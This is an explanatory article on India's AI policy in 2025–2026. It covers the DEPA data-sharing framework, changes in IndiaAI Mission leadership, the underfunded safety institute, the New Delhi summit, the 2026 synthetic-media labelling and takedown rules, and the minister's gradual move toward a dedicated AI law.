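Under DEPA, a developer sends a model to train on data in a controlled computing environment, instead of collecting copies of the data as developers normally do. The developer does not receive the underlying records. A contract limits what the developer can use the data for, and a log tracks where the data came from and how the developer used it. webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) also mentions "privacy-enhancing safeguards". These are necessary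 because a model can memorise pieces of its training data and reproduce them later.

Krishnan said the framework would open up large datasets while protecting privacy and commercial confidentiality. It fits his general approach of giving organisations a technical procedure and a model contract without changing the law. But a handbook cannot require a hospital or a bank to take part, and those with valuable data may see little reason to.

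### Abhishek Singh and the IndiaAI Mission

Singh joined the IAS in 1995 and belongs to its cadre in Nagaland, a small state in the north-east. He began his second stint at MeitY on 2 October 2019 and stayed for six and a half years, unusually long for one ministry. Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle* reports that he headed MyGov (the government's platform for consulting citizens), the National e-Governance Division, the Digital India Corporation and the IndiaAI Mission while there. He was also an additional secretary, one rank below Krishnan.

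Singh ran the mission while he was also director general of the National Informatics Centre (NIC), which builds and hosts the government's computer systems. NIC manages more than 10,000 government applications and websites, and its budget for 2026-27 is about Rs 1,600 crore, well above the mission's. When Singh appeared before the parliamentary committee in February 2026, its minutes listed him only as head of NIC. Holding both jobs had some practical value, since the mission's own computer will stand in an NIC data centre, but it meant that India's main AI programme had a part-time chief.

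#### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, and Singh's mission set it up. The institute's hub is in the mission, and "spokes" at universities and other partners carry out the research. Its money comes from the mission's safe and trusted AI component, which has Rs 20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) over five years, or 0.2 per cent of the mission's total budget. Britain gave the forerunner of its own institute an initial £100 million.

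The Indian institute's output is mainly research grants. By late 2025 the mission had chosen thirteen projects in two rounds, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and making a model "unlearn" data. These tools are useful, and several deal with problems common in India, such as cloned voices. The British institute is best known for a different kind of work, testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. The Indian institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, and it could not do much testing on its budget.

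### The AI Impact Summit of February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. MeitY organised it, and Singh's mission did much of the preparation.

The summit's main diplomatic result was a declaration endorsed by nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China. It is voluntary, like those of the earlier summits. Vaishnaw also counted more than $250 billion in investment pledges for infrastructure, though companies often spread such pledges over many years and do not always keep them. The summit also produced smaller outputs, including Digital India's *AI Impact Casebooks on Energy and Accessibility Released* (2026) and a working report on access to computing, which NeGD describes.

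The organisation went less well. Visitors complained of long queues on the first day, and exhibitors complained that security staff cleared the halls before a visit by Modi. The most embarrassing incident involved the private Galgotias University, near Delhi, which presented a Chinese-made robot dog as its own innovation. Officials told the university to leave, and it apologised, blaming a badly informed representative.

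On the summit's second day, Vaishnaw apologised to anyone who had run into difficulties. At the closing press conference, with Prasada and Krishnan beside him, he talked about the summit's scale and results, according to Digital India's *Archive Press Releases*.

MeitY was a little more candid four days later, when its officials appeared before the parliamentary committee. The chairman congratulated them on a successful event. A ministry representative explained that startups had received exhibition space almost free and universities had paid subsidised prices, and promised that the ministry would choose exhibitors and allocate space more carefully in future. This is a fair explanation of the robot dog affair, since a ministry that wants to fill a hall with cheap stalls has little time to check what exhibitors are showing.

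### Singh's transfer and the new leadership

On 31 March 2026 the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet moved Singh to the education ministry's National Testing Agency, which runs the entrance examinations for medical and engineering colleges. The order named no successor at MeitY (Business Today, 2026).

Singh's move was probably routine, although its timing, less than six weeks after the summit, invited speculation. Tech Observer found no official document linking it to the summit, and the same order reassigned several other senior officials. Singh had already been at MeitY for longer than the government usually likes, and in February it had placed him on the list of officers eligible to become secretaries. The new post carried a secretary's rank and pay, so it was a promotion, though to an agency that had been in trouble since a medical entrance paper leaked in 2024. He was still running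 the agency in September, according to Hindustan Times' *NTA aims to export Indian exam system as global 'digital public good'* (2026).

The mission waited more than nine weeks for a new chief. On 5 June it announced that Saurabh Vijay had joined as chief executive and that Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, had become chief operating officer. Vijay is an IAS officer of the 1998 batch from Maharashtra and a civil engineer from IIT Delhi. He previously controlled spending in the state's finance department, according to webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That experience is relevant to a programme whose main difficulty is spending its budget well, but nothing in his published background concerns AI.

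Vijay is also chief executive of the Aadhaar agency, the Unique Identification Authority of India, which keeps the biometric records of more than 1.3 billion people. He was new to that job as well, since his predecessor still held it in late February. As under Singh, one officer is in charge of both the AI programme and a much larger digital service. Unlike Singh, Vijay had no long experience of the ministry, so Shrivastava, who has a post inside MeitY, probably does more of the daily work.

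## Vaishnaw's changing position on an AI law

In April 2023 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was not considering an AI law. By October 2026 he held that the risks of AI required one. His view changed gradually, and he has never fully explained why.

### From "not considering" to "open to the idea"

In a written reply on 5 April 2023, Vaishnaw told Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of the lower house, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). He acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, but said that government agencies were already working on standards and best practices. The government's reason for holding back was economic. MeitY expected AI to have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship and business, as The Morung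 Express' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* reported.

A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, head of the Indian software company Zoho, had asked the government to regulate AI immediately, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. In an open letter, Vembu and two others, including a co-founder of the think tank iSPIRT, accepted that a developing country needs AI but feared for millions of jobs. They warned that powerful AI could be a "harbinger of chaotic – and potentially catastrophic – consequences for humanity", as quoted in Telematics Wire's *India*. Vaishnaw's reply was also hard to reconcile with his own deputy Chandrasekhar's consultation, then under way, on a Digital India Act with a chapter on AI.

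Deepfakes were the first problem to change his position. In November 2023 he met representatives of the platforms and promised that new regulations on deepfakes would come soon. The ministry instead issued advisories, including a March 2024 permit scheme that it later withdrew, and binding rules took more than two years.

In July 2024, reporters at a government AI conference in Delhi asked Vaishnaw when India would regulate AI. "Discussions are on. It requires political consensus," he replied, according to Outlook Business's *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required*. He added that all sections of society should understand AI's threats and potential before the government took legal action.

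In December 2024, Vaishnaw gave Parliament two different answers within a week. On the 6th, a member of the upper house asked whether the government planned an AI law and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw did not answer yes or no in his written reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024). He listed hallucination, bias, misinformation and deepfakes as risks, followed by the measures already in place, chiefly the data protection law and the 2021 rules for platforms. Five days later, he told the lower house that the government was "open to the idea" of a new law if the House agreed and there was a consensus in society. The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024) reports his reason, that any law would have to weigh accountability for false stories against freedom of speech.

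That is a real difficulty, but Vaishnaw himself made consensus a condition. Modi's coalition has a majority in the lower house, and in 2023 the government passed the data protection law over the opposition's protests.

### The techno-legal approach

During 2025 Vaishnaw began to argue that India had found a better way than a statute to limit harm from AI. He calls it the techno-legal approach, which combines technical tools with legal rules. At the launch of two government reports that September, he contrasted India with countries that "treat it as a legal challenge, believing a law will ensure safety", according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*.

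Parliament can ban deceptive deepfakes, but a court cannot punish anyone for one unless somebody can show that it is fake. In January 2026 Vaishnaw told the World Economic Forum in Davos that India was developing detection systems accurate enough to withstand judicial scrutiny. According to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026), he also mentioned tools to reduce bias and to make models "unlearn" material before release.

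The techno-legal approach does not rule out legislation. Patel (2026), in *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*, described it as pairing robust legislation with home-grown tools. But a white paper that month from the office of the government's principal scientific adviser went further, arguing for building controls into AI systems and anchoring them in existing law rather than a new standalone law, according to Bansal (2026), in *Why India’s Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*.

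Vaishnaw's preference for growth also weighed against a new law. "Whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation," he said in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*. "As it is, we are a country with many laws," his secretary, Krishnan, told a business audience on 16 December 2025, adding that he would avoid another unless it was "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Three days later, Prasada told the upper house that the official position was that a new "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that covers every sector, was "not required at this stage", according to a Press Information Bureau release (2025).

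The weakness of the approach is that it doesn't oblige anyone to use the tools. India's guidelines are voluntary and its safety institute mostly funds research, so platforms could ignore even a good deepfake detector. MeitY had to write binding rules to make platforms act.

### The 2026 rules on AI-generated content

MeitY published the rules on 10 February 2026 as amendments to the intermediary rules of 2021, and they took effect ten days later. The law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in India* calls them the country's first binding obligations specific to AI, although they apply only to intermediaries.

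The rules cover audio, images and video created or altered by computer so that they look or sound authentic. Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work are exempt. The definition does not include text, so Gemini's 2024 answer about Modi would not have needed a label.

A service that lets people make such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the service. The largest social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the post accordingly. Platforms must not let anyone remove the label or the metadata. These rules are the clearest example of the techno-legal approach, because the law requires labelling and relies on software to carry it out. The approach is therefore limited by what the software can do. A screen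 recording of a labelled video has none of the original's metadata, so the next platform has to detect the fake for itself.

The ministry also cut the time limits for removing content. The new limits apply to all unlawful material, whether or not it was made with AI.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
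| Most other complaints from users | 15 days | 7 days |

A platform that knowingly allows unlawful synthetic content, or fails to act on it, loses its safe harbour, so a victim or a prosecutor can take legal action against it over the user's post. The person who made the content remains liable under ordinary criminal law.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, objected mainly to the three-hour limit. It argued that nobody could properly review an order in that time, so platforms would rely on automated systems and take down lawful posts to be safe. Officials answered that a harmful clip can go viral long before 36 hours have passed, and that large platforms can act faster.

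Both are right about the problem they describe, but the ministry's reply does not deal with wrongful removals. A platform risks its safe harbour if it hesitates over political satire, but risks little more than annoying a user if it deletes it. The ministry was more accommodating towards industry, dropping an October 2025 proposal that labels fill at least a tenth of the picture. It has since proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video, so this dispute is not over.

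### The turn of 2026

By then some of the pressure for a law came from Vaishnaw's own party. Sujeet Kumar, a BJP member of the upper house from Odisha, told entrepreneurs on 31 January that India had data centres and talent but "what is lacking is a good regulatory framework", according to ThePrint's *India lacks good regulatory framework for Artificial Intelligence, says Odisha BJP MP* (2026). Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) reports that Parliament's cross-party Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology called for a comprehensive AI law in March, and that the governance group MeitY set up in April was to look for regulatory gaps and assess whether existing law needed amending.

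Vaishnaw publicly changed his position on 9 June, in an interview with the news agency PTI. Asked whether India would pass a dedicated law or keep amending its rules, he called the topic very complex and said, "I do think that there is a requirement for a new law." He argued that AI had made the world very different from what it was in 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act, according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

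This is a sound reason for a law, but it doesn't explain the timing well. When he ruled out a law in 2023, the act was already 23 years old and ChatGPT was in wide use.

Krishnan took the same position as his minister on 3 July. He said in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) that he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation "when the time is right", and that "it appears that the time is getting right". His account broadly fits the statements from 2024 onwards, but not the one from April 2023. On 9 July he announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and start drafting.

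Krishnan also offered a better clue to what had changed. He said in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. In June, India's central bank told banks to report by the end of the month on their exposure to cyberattacks by frontier AI, and a deputy governor confirmed that the government was discussing models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the IAPP. The risk from frontier models probably did more to change minds in the ministry than deepfakes, which had been a growing problem for years, because it was new.

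Vaishnaw himself spoke in general terms. In an interview reported on 18 September by the Telugu news site Gulte, he said that new technology brings problems as well as benefits, so regulation has a role in keeping users safe, as long as it does not obstruct the technology. The government was still discussing with technology companies whether more rules were needed.

### A consultation paper, promised and delayed

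On 8 October 2026, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw said that the government would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Safety was "the most important point", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders linked to AI, and the training and retraining of workers. He called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", because people believe and act on them.

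Vaishnaw said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility." He did not say which companies, although the developer of a model, the startup that builds a product on it and the platform that carries the output could each be responsible for the same harm. The 2025 guidelines had already recommended a review of existing liability law, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), so the consultation paper is an obvious place to settle which companies are responsible.

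Two details of the speech suggest that the work was at an early stage. Vaishnaw said he would "request the department" to produce the paper, three months after Krishnan had announced that drafting would begin. He also spoke of "regulations" and repeated that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). MeitY can issue regulations without a new law, as it did in February.

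He removed most of that ambiguity on 23 October at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported him as saying that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation. He also asked the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, and wanted human oversight of AI systems and their uses. The consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks", a less definite timeline than he had given a fortnight earlier. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not say what had prompted the change.

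The original deadline passed in the first week of November. On 6 December the paper had still not appeared, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption.

The explanation is plausible because most of the subjects Vaishnaw listed in October concern harm to individual users, and a paper written around deepfakes would need substantial changes to deal with models that threaten banks or encryption. But the models will keep changing, so MeitY will never publish the paper if it waits for them to settle. After publishing it, MeitY would still have to collect comments, draft a bill and take it through the Cabinet and Parliament. The data protection law took nearly four years from the first bill to the final act.

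### Would a law slow Indian firms?

While the paper was pending, Vaishnaw continued to promote AI. On 6 November technology shares fell around the world, as investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would bring tighter AI regulation. Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that, when asked whether this was an opportunity for India, he replied that the industry was going through a "very tumultuous" period and that India remained focused on becoming the application capital of the world. He means that Indian companies should lead in using AI in fields such as agriculture, health care and education, whoever builds the most advanced models. Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026) describes him making a similar case earlier in Davos, emphasising large-scale adoption and economic returns.

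The government also intends to buy AI systems. After the February summit, ministries sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI, and Vaishnaw plans to approve a list of companies and startups that can bid for such projects.

He seems to regard this aim as compatible with a law. In June he promised to balance the two "in a manner that innovation keeps happening, while our citizens remain safe". His earlier remark about tilting towards innovation implies that the two can conflict. He has not said whether the tilt still applies now that he wants legislation.

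Opponents of an AI law worry most about its effect on small companies. Mondaq's *India's Multilayered, Decentralised and Principle-Driven AI Governance Framework* describes the government's long-standing concern that "premature codification risks stifling India's entrepreneurial technology ecosystem". In 2023 Analytics India Magazine reported experts' warnings that excessive bureaucracy could stifle young AI companies. The fear is reasonable, as it was when founders objected to the permit scheme, but the burden on Indian firms would depend on how the law was designed. Duties on the most capable models would fall mainly on American companies, while duties on uses such as lending or diagnosis would fall on the application builders Vaishnaw wants to encourage.

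The best counterargument is that Indian companies are already regulated, but unpredictably. When WhatsApp announced optional usernames in June 2026, MeitY gave it three days to explain why it should not lose legal protection over the feature, and asked it to hold back the Indian launch. An IAPP columnist noted that the episode had raised the question of whether safe harbour was serving as "a prelaunch product-approval mechanism". The 2024 permit scheme raised the same question for AI.

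The lack of a law also hurts victims. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and asked why people should have to go to court over clearly abusive material. Unlike a minister, most people whose faces or voices are used in deepfakes cannot afford to sue. A statute could give them a quicker remedy and give companies a settled list of duties, but only if Parliament defines the harms more precisely than MeitY did in March 2024.
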